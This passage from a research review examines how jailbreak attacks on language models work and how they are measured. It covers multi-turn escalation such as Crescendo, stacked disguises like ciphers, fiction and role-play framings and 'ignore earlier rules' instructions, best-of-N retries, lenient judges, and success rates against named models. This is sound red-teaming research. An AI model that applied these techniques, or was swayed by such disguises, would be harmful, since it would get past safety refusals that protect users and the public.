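Here ε is the largest drop in score the researchers allow. Dividing H_eff by j gives the share of messages the attack still needs.

One five-turn attack ended with a score of 5 out of 5. When replayed without the earlier turns, the last message scored 4 and the last two together scored 5. The effective horizon was therefore two turns, or 40% of the original sequence.

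The study tested two automated attacks, one that searches for a route during the conversation and one that learns a strategy through training. In tests on 200 harmful requests with a limit of five turns, successful attacks of three or more turns needed only about 50% to 60% of their messages on average. A larger run produced 111 successful five-turn attacks, which needed an average of 51% of their messages, or between two and three. Wei, Lee and Erichson call this effective-horizon compression.

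The figures for two-turn attacks were higher, at 73% and 68%, but a two-turn attack must need either half of its messages or both. If a share x needed just the last message, an average of 0.73 means that 0.5x + (1 − x) = 0.73, so x = 0.54. The final message alone was therefore enough for 54% of those attacks, and for 64% with the other method.

The method may underestimate how many turns an attack needs. A model's answers vary from run to run, and a single lucky replay is enough to give a short horizon. Suppose a five-turn attack needs all five messages, but each of the four shorter versions has a 20% chance of succeeding by luck. At least one will succeed in 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% of cases. The researchers acknowledge that repeated replays would give more robust estimates.

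They also tested whether the unneeded history hinders attacks. They continued failed attacks on 159 requests for up to five more turns, starting from the highest-scoring point of each original conversation. For one of the two attack methods, keeping the full history up to that point raised the average success rate across six models by 10.5 percentage points. Keeping only the history needed to recover the score raised it by 17.4 points, with slightly fewer queries overall. The other method also did better with the shorter history (19.2 points against 14.2), but it used about 40% more queries, so extra attempts may explain some of that gain.

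Some of these targets were recent. Within the first five turns, the more successful attack worked on 80.5% of requests against Llama 3.3 70B but only 13.8% against GPT-5.6 Luna. Many numbers in this literature come from older models and shouldn't be read as estimates for current ones.

### Where the two findings agree and differ

Both studies count against the accumulation hypothesis. Li and colleagues found that repeated rewording barely helped the attacker, and Wei, Lee and Erichson found that removing half the history often did not weaken the attack and could even strengthen it.

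Accounts differ on how much of the earlier conversation matters. Li and colleagues say success depends on how an attacker spreads the aim across the whole conversation. If the last two or three messages are enough, much of that arrangement no longer has any effect by the end.

The results differ partly because the studies asked different questions. Replaying an attack is easier than finding it, and the early turns may have shown the attacker what to ask later. An attacker could need five turns to discover two messages that work. The effective horizon counts only those two messages, as the paper that introduced it points out.

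The order of the last few messages could also explain both results. Most of the longer attacks still needed some set-up before the final message, and a rising order might work mainly because it puts the right question just before the last one. Russinovich and Salem's swear-word test shows that this can't be true of every conversation, since dropping the first of three messages ruined the attack. A direct test would replay only the final turns of the rising sequences used by Li and colleagues. If the success rate stayed the same, the longer build-up would help in finding the attack but wouldn't be needed to carry it out.

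### What changes inside the model

Zhao and colleagues studied single messages and showed that a model can represent harmfulness separately from its tendency to refuse. In a conversation, these representations can also change from turn to turn.

Bullwinkel and colleagues examined five successful Crescendo conversations. They kept the final harmful answer the same and varied how many of the preceding turns the model could read. They then used a probe to classify each token of the answer as harmful or benign. The probe was trained on single-message exchanges and was more than 99% accurate on them.

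As the researchers restored more of the conversation, the probe classified fewer tokens of the same answer as harmful. The biggest drop usually came when they restored just one earlier turn. This fits the short effective horizons, although one study measured hidden states and the other measured attack success. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct request, the answer's representation moved back towards the harmful examples.

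The proposed explanation is that no single message is explicitly harmful, so the model's internal representations stay in a "benign" region and it keeps complying. This is plausible, but five successful attacks on two versions of one small model can't establish it. Without failed attacks for comparison, it's unclear whether the shift in representations causes compliance or happens in any long conversation.

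Accumulated context can have a strong effect when it consists of examples of bad behaviour. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) studied attacks that put many such examples before a harmful request. In two small models, the representation of the same request moved steadily from the harmful region towards the benign one as the number of examples grew. This shows that length can matter if the added text keeps shifting the representation in the same direction, although the prompts weren't real conversations.

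Probes can also become misleading as a conversation develops. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3 27B's hidden states that separated true answers from false ones. They then replayed conversations in which a model made strange claims about itself, such as being conscious. For questions on the conversation's topic, the direction reversed, so true answers looked false and vice versa. General science questions were largely unaffected.

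The reversal happened even when another model had written the conversation, which agrees with Bullwinkel and colleagues' finding that authorship matters little. The reversal was much weaker when the text was explicitly a science-fiction story. Lampinen and colleagues didn't study refusal, but their result makes probe results in refusal studies harder to interpret. If a probe trained on single messages classifies an answer as benign after five turns, the model's assessment may have changed, or the probe may no longer measure the same thing.

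Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, seem at first to have found the opposite of Bullwinkel and colleagues. They studied agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, and found that harmful conversations moved the hidden state *towards* an unsafe direction. If h₀ is the state before the conversation, h_(t+1) the state after update t, and u the unsafe direction, the total movement is

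A_t = Σ (h_(i+1) − h_i) · u = (h_(t+1) − h₀) · u,

where the sum runs over all the updates so far. Suppose the alarm threshold is 0.8. Five turns that each add 0.2 will cross it, though none comes close alone. Unfortunately, so will 20 harmless turns that each add 0.05.

This harmless drift made harmful runs harder to detect on a benchmark that hid harmful instructions among ordinary tool use. Across six models, the raw signal was higher for a harmful run than for a harmless one between 57% and 71% of the time, where chance is 50%. Removing the main patterns of harmless drift from the direction raised this to between 90% and 98%. On another benchmark, where every turn advanced the harmful task, both versions reached at least 99%.

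The two studies may be compatible because they looked for different signals. Bullwinkel and colleagues used a probe trained on single exchanges, while Wang and colleagues learned their direction from the changes between turns in harmful and harmless runs. The probe could classify a conversation as benign even when the direction marks it as unsafe. If so, the model would have information about the growing risk, but its refusal training would not have taught it to use that information. Because the studies used different models and tasks, testing this would require applying both measures to the same conversations, including ones where the attack failed.

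## What happens when two disguises are combined in one message

People who try to jailbreak models by hand often use several techniques at once. For *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), annotators labelled the techniques human testers used in conversations to attack a model. Most conversations got more than one label, and role-play was the most common component of the combined attacks.

Combining techniques didn't obviously help those testers. The most effective combined attack, a well-known role-play, succeeded 31.8% of the time after the researchers excluded one unusually easy task. Two techniques used alone succeeded in 12 of 36 conversations (33%) and 12 of 41 (29%). The testers chose their own techniques and worked on different tasks, so we can't tell from these rates what a second disguise adds.

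A second disguise could help or hinder an attack. Wrapping an encoded request in a story might make the model less likely to refuse, but it also gives the model more to interpret before it can answer. The second disguise might even undo the first. Finding out which happens more often requires testing many combinations, as well as each disguise on its own.

### A test of every pair

Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Jailbreaking*, combined twelve simple disguises two at a time. Two change the characters: a cipher replaces each letter, and "obfuscation" scatters symbols through the words. Others translate or paraphrase the request. Most of the rest are framings, such as fiction, role-play and false claims that the request is acceptable.

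A language model applied each disguise by following written instructions. To combine two, the researchers gave the first rewritten message to a second rewriter. If p is the original request and M₁ and M₂ are the two disguises, the final message is

p⁽²⁾ = M₂(M₁(p)).

The order of the two disguises affects whether both remain in the final message. Suppose the first rewriter puts "The library opens at nine" into leetspeak, giving "Th3 l1br4ry 0p3ns 4t n1n3", and the second paraphrases it as "Visitors can enter the library from 9 a.m.", which removes the leetspeak. If the paraphrase comes first, the result is "V1s1t0rs c4n 3nt3r th3 l1br4ry fr0m 9 4.m.", which keeps both changes.

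Twelve disguises make 12 × 11 = 132 ordered pairs. The researchers applied every pair to each of 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, producing 68,640 combined messages for each target model. The targets were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek's chat model.

### Completeness and validity

A pair of disguises had to pass two tests. One was completeness, which means that both disguises survive in the final message. In the library example, leetspeak followed by paraphrasing fails this test, but the reverse order passes. Bugnot and colleagues used language models to look for traces of each disguise and counted how many of the 520 messages contained both.

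Validity asks whether the pair works better than the better of its two parts:

ASR(M₁ then M₂) > max(ASR(M₁), ASR(M₂)).

If two disguises succeed on 10% and 40% of requests separately and on 30% together, the pair is three times as successful as the weaker disguise. It still fails the validity test, because an attacker would succeed more often with the stronger disguise alone.

An answer counted as a success only if one judge ruled it unsafe and another ruled that it satisfied the original request. This is stricter than checking only whether the answer is unsafe. The first judge matched 94.35% of the labels on a separate set of 10,798 model outputs. The researchers give no such figure for the second judge.

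### Most single disguises are weak

Before combining the disguises, Bugnot and colleagues measured each one alone on all 520 requests. The average in the last column below excludes fiction.

| Model | Average of all twelve | Fiction | Character obfuscation | Average without fiction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.8% | 69.9% | 0.0% | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek chat | 11.9% | 63.1% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
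| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.0% | 46.6% | 0.0% | 3.4% |

Fiction accounts for much of the average on every model and more than half of it on GPT-4 Turbo. Role-play, which is also a framing, succeeded on only 1.7% to 8.3% of requests. Knowing that a disguise is a framing therefore doesn't help much in predicting how well it will work.

These differences also make the validity test much harder for some pairs than for others. Fiction appears in 22 of the 132 pairs, and each of those has to beat a rate between 46.6% and 69.9%, while a pair of weak disguises might need to beat only 3%.

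### Few pairs beat their better part

Only 5% to 14% of the 132 ordered pairs (about 7 to 18) passed both tests, depending on the target model. No pair consistently improved the success rate on all three models, and several that worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek failed on GPT-4 Turbo.

The percentages depend partly on how the researchers handled incomplete messages. For each model, they found the median number of complete messages per pair and excluded the pairs below it, so about half of the pairs could not pass, however successful their few complete messages were. Among the remaining pairs, roughly 10% to 28% passed, about twice the overall share. This is a fairer estimate of how often two disguises help each other when both survive.

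The median rule also undermines Bugnot and colleagues' conclusion that roughly half of the pairs fail to preserve both disguises. A median always puts about half of the pairs below it, so almost any data would give this result. The median itself is more informative. For DeepSeek it was 134 out of 520 messages, so in half of the pairs both disguises survived in about a quarter of the messages or fewer.

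### How disguises interfere with each other

Bugnot and colleagues use "destructive interference" to describe cases where one disguise damages another or makes the combined attack less effective. The clearest cases began with character obfuscation. Most pairs that started this way produced no complete messages because the scattered symbols disrupted the next rewrite. The cipher often caused the same problem, and paraphrasing an enciphered request generally failed to preserve both changes.

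False claims that the request was acceptable survived much better. Pairs that included them averaged about 420 complete messages out of 520, probably because a claim is easier to preserve than a particular pattern of symbols when the text around it is rewritten.

However, an attack could still fail when both disguises survived. One group of pairs combined an instruction to ignore earlier rules with obfuscation, translation, encryption or paraphrasing. Both disguises survived in an average of 338 messages, but the attack succeeded on only 0.76% of them. Most of these disguises were weak on their own, and combining them didn't make them effective.

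Other pairs seemed to gain a lot because one part was already strong. Adding fiction to a weak disguise often raised its success rate, but the pair still did worse than fiction alone, as in the invented example with rates of 10%, 40% and 30%. These pairs generally did even worse when fiction came first. Comparing each pair only with its weaker part would have made many of these failures look like successes.

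In *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions*, Huang (2024) kept later encodings from destroying earlier ones by applying them with ordinary code and requiring every step to be reversible. For example, reversing the word order of "The library opens at nine" and then applying ROT13 gives "avar ng bcraf yvoenel Gur". Undoing the ROT13 and then the word reversal recovers the original sentence.

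Even so, a random stack of encodings worked about as well on average as a single encoding. Attacks succeeded on 83.8% to 91.2% of requests to Claude and GPT-4o models when allowed 25 random stacks per request, but a single try succeeded much less often. These are 2024 models, but the result suggests that keeping both disguises intact does not by itself make them work better together.

Decoding errors may explain part of this. Suppose a model decodes each layer correctly 90% of the time, and errors in different layers are independent. It will decode two layers correctly 81% of the time and three layers 73% of the time. A second layer would have to raise the chance of avoiding refusal by more than a tenth to make up for the extra decoding errors.

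### How much weight the pair results can bear

The comparison behind the validity test is flawed because it uses two groups of requests that may differ in difficulty. Bugnot and colleagues calculated each pair's success rate only on messages where both disguises remained intact, but calculated the rates for single disguises on all 520 requests.

Suppose a single disguise succeeds on 20% of all requests, but on 40% of the easier half. If a second disguise survives only on the easier half, and the pair succeeds on 30% of those requests, the pair appears to beat the single disguise by 30% to 20%. But the single disguise succeeds on 40% of those same requests, so adding the second lowered the success rate. The pair could also look worse than it is if both disguises survived mainly on the harder requests. Comparing the pair and its parts on the same requests would avoid both errors.

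Chance could also affect which pairs count as valid, because a pair only has to outperform its better part by any amount. With 134 complete messages and a true success rate of 10%, sampling error alone gives a 95% range of about 5 percentage points either way. A pair exactly as good as its better part would pass about half the time. Bugnot and colleagues report no significance test, so some of the 7 to 18 successful pairs may have passed by chance.

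The completeness test introduces errors too. On 266 messages the researchers labelled by hand, the models that checked for each disguise were right 91.67% of the time on average. If their errors are independent, both checks will be right for only about 84% of messages (0.9167² = 0.84).

A more basic limitation is that completeness measures whether traces of the disguises are present, not whether the original request is intact. A chain could leave two recognisable disguises around a request that had lost its meaning. The target model might then fail to answer because it couldn't interpret the message, not because it had detected harm. Matched harmless requests would help separate these cases, as they did for encoded text in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, but the study didn't include them. It also doesn't report how the models responded to the plain requests, so readers can't tell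 whether the weakest disguises did better or worse than asking directly.

The paper is also inconsistent about fiction. In the results section, combining fiction with another disguise consistently did worse than fiction alone. But a table marks one pair ending in fiction as a gain on all three models, and the discussion lists fiction among the techniques that produced genuine gains. The table fits the results if its arrows compare the pair only with the weaker of its two disguises. The discussion is harder to reconcile, and the rates in the results section are the better guide.

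Combining disguises still seems unlikely to help in most cases. The different denominators could hide some real gains as well as create false ones, but most pairs failed because one disguise erased the other or because a strong disguise did better alone, and neither result depends on small differences in success rates. The finding that few pairs work is therefore more reliable than either the exact range of 5% to 14% or a claim that any particular pair works.

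All three target models are old, and Bugnot and colleagues chose them because they blocked direct requests but not every weak disguise. A model that refused everything would leave no differences to measure. The paper's conclusion that "current" models are broadly resilient to simple two-step combinations therefore goes too far. That resilience is also narrow, since fiction alone succeeded on 47% to 70% of requests.

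The attacks were also simple. Each chain had two steps, and the second rewriter had no information about whether the first had helped. Nobody revised a failed message or looked for a better order of steps. The researchers describe their results as a lower bound on the threat, since an attacker who chose techniques carefully could do better.

### Combinations designed to work together

In 2023, Wei and colleagues had reported much better results for combinations. They designed three by hand, one with three techniques, one with four and one with five. Each included an encoding and instructions that made a refusal harder to write, so each drew on both mismatched generalisation and competing objectives. The table gives success rates on their 32 harmful requests.

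| Model | Best of the first three parts alone | Three together | Four together | Five together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 34% | 56% | 69% | 94% |
| Claude v1.3 | 38% | 66% | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | 0% | 3% | 3% |

On GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, each of the three combinations succeeded more often than any of its parts that Wei and colleagues tested alone. The two largest also succeeded on between 86% and 93% of a separate set of 317 requests that the researchers hadn't seen while designing the attacks. Gains this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

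Adding more techniques didn't always help. On Claude v1.3, adding a fifth lowered the number of successful requests from 27 to 26, which is no real change. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the combinations almost completely failed. Nearly all of its replies were unclear, and it couldn't answer a harmless question in the same format, so it evidently couldn't parse the messages. The same model answered 97% of the harmful requests under each of two popular role-plays, so adding an encoding only made the attack less effective.

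Wei and colleagues also tested two ways of using one encoding, separately and together. On GPT-4, the two techniques succeeded on 9% and 6% of requests separately and on 34% together. On Claude v1.3, they succeeded on 0% and 3% separately and on 38% together. So combining two weak techniques can produce a much stronger attack, at least on these old models.

The 2023 and 2026 results differ partly because the researchers asked different questions. Wei and colleagues asked whether a well-designed combination could succeed, and showed with three examples that it could. Bugnot and colleagues tested every pair, including many that nobody would choose on purpose. Both studies can be right if a few combinations work well and most do not.

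The way each study built its combinations probably mattered too. Wei and colleagues chose techniques that did different jobs and assembled them into one prompt. In the later study, the second rewriter worked on the first one's output and could overwrite it. The earlier combinations also had more parts, and the studies used different models, requests and ways of judging success, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed.

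*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* reports another large gain, on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. One framing alone succeeded in one of seven categories of harm (14.3%). Adding a second raised this to five (71.4%), and adding a third left it at five. According to the paper, handling several tasks at once overloads the model's reasoning about safety.

This is much weaker evidence than the 2023 results. The researchers wrote only 70 prompts and tested only one of the three framings alone. If the second framing also succeeds in five categories on its own, the first contributes nothing to the pair. Readers can't check the result's validity without that figure. The researchers also didn't measure overload. The third framing should have added to the load, but it didn't raise the success rate.

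### Random and guided combinations on current models

FAR.AI's July 2026 tests for the *AI Security Leaderboard* compare random combinations with deliberate ones on much newer models. The testers collected 67 techniques, which could form more than 100 million valid combinations. They allowed at most one encoding or similar transformation in each combination, so none had the stacked encodings that Huang had studied. Some combinations included a fixed follow-up message and therefore took more than one turn.

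The tests covered 1,000 random combinations and 500 assembled by experts. A combination counted as a "universal jailbreak" if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas of serious harm.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46%) |
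| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |

Random combinations rarely reached the threshold, even on the two vulnerable models, but expert-guided ones often did. The experts concentrated on a few techniques that tended to raise the success rate, while the random combinations included many that had no effect or lowered it. This suggests that the choice of techniques matters more than their number. Zhu and colleagues also found combinations of several techniques among the jailbreaks they collected, most of which came from experienced testers.

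Expert guidance mainly made attacks more effective where random combinations already had some success. Across the ten pairings of a vulnerable model with an area of harm, the success rates of random and guided combinations were strongly correlated (rank correlation 0.93), so the experts don't seem to have found a new kind of weakness.

The leaderboard can't show whether a combination works better than its strongest technique alone, because it counts reliable jailbreaks and doesn't apply a validity test. An expert could have done well just by including one strong technique each time, much as fiction accounted for the success of many pairs in the earlier study.

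The testers found no successful combinations against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which is encouraging, but some may still exist. If the random sample was representative, finding none in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 1,000, or as many as 300,000 of the 100 million possible combinations. The testers also wouldn't have counted a combination that succeeded on half of the requests in every area, because their threshold was 75%. They didn't test attacks that adapt to the model's responses.

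## How to tell a combined effect from extra attempts and lenient scoring

A multi-turn attack gives the attacker several tries at the same request, which could make its success rate high even if escalation did nothing to weaken refusal. A lenient judge can also raise the rate by counting harmless answers as successes. Researchers have to rule out both explanations before concluding that disguise and escalation work better together.

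### How repeated attempts add up

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, so the result of one has no effect on the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If an attack has a 5% chance of succeeding on each independent try, the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, so its attack success rate (ASR) would be about 40%.

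The 2025 paper *Multi-turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* argues that extra attempts explain much of the success of multi-turn attacks. If that is right, a multi-turn attack should do little better than a single-message attack retried the same number of times.

Repetition alone can produce a high success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with the model's output set to be unusually random. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods used the same requests and about 50 attempts per method. The best method reached 88% on this model, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

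The 83% probably overstates the harm, because many of the requests were harmless, and repeating a harmless question until the model answers it isn't a jailbreak. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one where an answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a similar test with 50 requests from AdvBench, which are more clearly harmful. When Llama 2 7B answered each plain request once, none succeeded. When it answered each one 100 times, the success rate was 50%, 80% or 100%, depending on the judge. An informal reading of the answers gave a rate of about 42%.

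These experiments used single messages, and the evidence on conversations is mixed. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) found that whether several turns beat one depended on the task and the model, although later turns always exposed some new failures. Wei, Lee and Erichson found that successful attacks needed only about half of their messages, so some turns may have been little more than failed attempts, though the attacker may have learned from them.

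### Where independence fails

The formula assumes that every request is equally hard. If half of the requests succeed 10% of the time and the other half never do, the average is still 5%, but ten attempts succeed on only 33% of requests because more attempts don't help with the second half. If 5% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the rate stays at 5% however many attempts are made. When attempts are independent but requests differ in difficulty, using the average p in the formula overstates the result.

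Some of the clearest figures come from prompt injection, a related attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. The formula predicts 38% for ten, which is close, and 99% for 100, which is far too high. For the newer Claude Opus 5, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The formula predicts about 3% for 15, but rounding in the 0.2% figure could explain most of the gap.

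Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, let the chance of success vary between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities between 0 and 1. For a large number of attempts N, this gives

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − C · N^(−α),

where C and α depend on the attack, the model, the judge and the set of requests. A smaller α means that more requests are very hard, so the remaining failures disappear more slowly.

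The study's best method used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Applying the simple formula to each request separately gave an average error of 12.04 points and generally predicted too little success. This is probably because a request with no successes in 100 attempts gets p = 0, so the formula predicts no success however many more attempts are made.

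Which of two attacks works better can also depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random changes to letters did worse than a specially trained attack on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that even α changes as attempts increase, so a curve fitted to a small number of attempts may predict poorly for a much larger number.

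Attempts within one conversation can also affect each other. An attacker who learns from refusals may raise p on later tries, in which case the formula underestimates the overall success rate. A history full of refusals may instead lower p. In *SoK*, Llama 3.3 70B answered 5% of direct requests, so ten independent tries should have reached 40%, close to the rate for escalation, but rewording after refusals reached only 9%. Ten fresh conversations might have done better than ten rewordings in the same conversation.

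### Attacks compared under the same limits

Chouldechova and colleagues traced one published result to very unequal numbers of attempts. A method that varied the model's output settings scored 89%, while a rival that searched for text to add to the request scored 31%. But the first method had 392 chances to succeed on each request, and the second had one. If each answer had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time.

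Changing how many answers each attack can draw from the model can reverse which attack scores higher. When Nguyen and colleagues tested Vicuna 7B, an attack that repeatedly rewrote the request succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 answers per request, while a fictional framing succeeded on 32% with one. When both were allowed up to five answers, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and the framing rose to 66%. The rewriting attack also went from five starting points to one, so the smaller number of answers may not explain the whole drop.

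*MT-JailBench* applied the same kind of control to five published multi-turn attacks. Zhang and colleagues ran each one on four models with its original budget and with the limit of ten interactions, and scored it both with its own judge and by requiring three judges to agree. The results for GPT-4o were:

| Attack | Own judge, original budget | Own judge, limited budget | Three judges, original budget | Three judges, limited budget |
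|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

Crescendo rose from fourth place to first, while Chain of Attack fell from first to third. On GPT-5, Chain of Attack's success rate dropped from 81.1% to 11.3% with both controls applied. Crescendo's rate also fell, from 24.1% to 18.3%, but it moved from last place to second. X-Teaming came first on GPT-5, with 25.2%, and Crescendo came first on the other three models.

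The smaller budget and the stricter judging affected the attacks to different degrees. Averaged over the four models, the smaller budget lowered the success rate of ActorBreaker by 29 percentage points, X-Teaming by 23 and Chain of Attack by 20, but Foot-in-the-Door by only 4. Requiring three judges reduced Foot-in-the-Door's rate by 66 points and Chain of Attack's by 50, but Crescendo's by only 8. Crescendo's small gain on GPT-4o under the tighter budget is probably variation between runs.

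However, the three-judge rule favors attacks that already used the strictest of the three judges. Crescendo, X-Teaming and ActorBreaker did, so adding the other two judges was bound to lower their success rates less. An attack guided by a lenient judge may also stop as soon as that judge scores an answer as a success, before the attack obtains an answer that a stricter judge would accept. The controlled rates for Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door may therefore be lower than those attacks could achieve with a better judge.

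Zhang and colleagues then started from Crescendo and replaced its components one at a time. The component that writes the messages accounted for most of the variation in success. Changing how the attack revises a failed message, or how it decides whether to continue, retry or restart, made a moderate difference. Crescendo and X-Teaming both write each message in response to the conversation so far, which may be why they did best with limited attempts. These results are some evidence that success depends on more than the number of attempts.

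Repeating one fixed strategy with random variation over 15 full runs eventually worked about as well as using a set of different strategies. An attack that recombined strong components beat both of its source attacks on 19 of 21 models. But the researchers kept the best version of each component before testing the next, so the experiment can't separate the effect of combining two components from their individual effects.

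### When a judge creates the effect

A disguise can change how often the judge is wrong. Let a be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For one attempt per request, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

E(ASR) = TPR · a + FPR · (1 − a).

Suppose the true attack success rate is 10% both with and without an encoding, and the judge recognises 90% of real successes. If the judge also counts 5% of failures as successes in plain text, the measured rate is 13.5%. If it counts 30% of failures as successes when the request is encoded, the measured rate rises to 36%, and the whole increase comes from the judge's errors.

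Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into less common languages. Across three models, a judge that only looked for refusal phrases gave this attack 96.0%, the highest of eight attacks. A judge that scored how specific and convincing the answers were gave it 2.7%, the lowest. In 31 of the 50 final answers from Vicuna, the model had translated the request back into English without refusing it or helping with it.

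*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports a similar problem with a guard model, a classifier that flags harmful text. The guard model overstated the success of encoding and code attacks by 41–68% compared with a judge that checked whether the attacked model had completed the task. It could flag an answer as harmful just because the answer repeated the request.

Judges can also undercount successes. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, a classifier trained on human preferences found no successes for a fictional framing on three models, while the judge that scored specificity put the framing's success rate at 37.3%. But the same classifier put the success rate for translation at 62.7%, far higher than the other judge did. So no single correction for leniency would make these results comparable.

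Some disagreement comes from different definitions of success. *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026) had four judges score the same answers to code-based attacks. All four rated the same condition as safer, but the attack success rates they reported differed by a factor of two to four. They differed in whether they counted a program that had the structure of an attack without its harmful content. Comparing conditions under one judge is more reliable than using the absolute rate, if the judge makes similar errors in both.

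Judge errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly accepts 2% of failed answers and its errors are independent, ten failures give an 18% chance of at least one apparent success. A long attack can therefore seem to work even if the model never provides anything harmful.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tried to reduce these errors by having five models from different vendors check each apparent success. At least four had to agree, and the same panel judged every target. Requiring four to agree should remove many isolated mistakes, but the judges may still misread encoded answers in the same way. People should also label a sample from every condition, including answers that the judges rejected.

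### Testing four conditions

To isolate a combined effect, researchers need to test the same requests under four conditions: neither technique, the disguise alone, the escalation alone, and both. Here is an example with invented success rates:

| | No escalation | Escalation |
|---|---:|---:|
| No disguise | 2% | 20% |
| Disguise | 6% | 30% |

All four conditions need the same limit on attempts. If the escalating attack can send ten messages, the plain and disguised requests should each get ten tries in fresh conversations. Retries and restarts should count towards the limit in every condition. An attack may also use other models to write or revise its messages. The limit doesn't cover those calls, so researchers should report them separately.

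Researchers should also choose the disguise before the test. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 36 versions of one encoding attack on Mistral 7B. The best version succeeded on 81% of requests, about five times the typical result. If researchers try many versions of the combination but only one version of each technique alone, the combination benefits from extra attempts that don't appear in its reported budget.

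Factorial designs, which test every combination of two or more factors, are common in medicine. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) works through an example with two kinds of text message meant to help people stop smoking. Each kind helped less when people also received the other. Statisticians call this an antagonistic interaction, and a trial that tested the two kinds only separately could not have found it.

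### What the combination should beat

An interaction effect is the difference between the result of two techniques together and what their separate effects predict. The simplest prediction adds the separate gains to the baseline, as *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) does in a study of ordinary programming requests. In the invented example, the disguise adds 4 percentage points to the baseline of 2%, and the escalation adds 18:

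2% + 4% + 18% = 24%.

The measured 30% is 6 points higher, so the interaction effect is +6 points. The validity test for pairs of disguises is different because it checks only whether the pair beats the better of its two parts, here 20%.

An interaction is hard to measure with precision because its estimate combines the errors of four rates. With 100 separate requests in each condition, the 95% range around the 6-point estimate would be about 13 points either way. With 159, as in *MT-JailBench*, it would still be about 10. Using the same requests in all four conditions may narrow the range, but a small test could easily miss a real effect of this size or report one that isn't there.

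Uncertain labels make a combined effect even harder to identify. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) measured an interaction of +35.0 points between two components of role-play prompts, averaged over four models. Allowing every unclear or uncertain judgment to go either way gave a range from −10.2 to +64.4. These worst-case bounds don't estimate how often the judge was wrong, but they include negative values, which would mean that the two components interfere with each other.

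Even with perfect measurements, the answer depends on how researchers predict the combined rate. They could treat the disguise and the escalation as two independent chances to succeed. The attack then fails only if both fail, which gives

1 − (0.94 × 0.80) = 24.8%.

This counts the plain request's 2% chance of success twice, because it is part of both the 6% and the 20%. Correcting for that gives 23.3%. The pair looks better than expected under either estimate.

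The third method uses odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The baseline odds are 0.02/0.98, or about 0.020. The disguise multiplies them by 3.13, and the escalation multiplies them by 12.25. If both multipliers still apply when the techniques are combined, the odds become about 0.78, which is a success rate of 44%. The pair reached only 30%, so by this method it looks much worse than expected.

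| Prediction | Expected rate | Measured rate minus expected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Add the separate gains | 24% | +6 points |
| Treat them as independent chances | 24.8% | +5.2 points |
| Multiply the odds | 44% | −14 points |

All of these calculations are valid. Adding the gains suits a defender who wants to know how many more requests will get through. Using odds suits logistic regression, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no results, and never produces a predicted rate above 100%. Researchers should choose a calculation before they see the results, or report the four rates so that readers can do the other calculations themselves.

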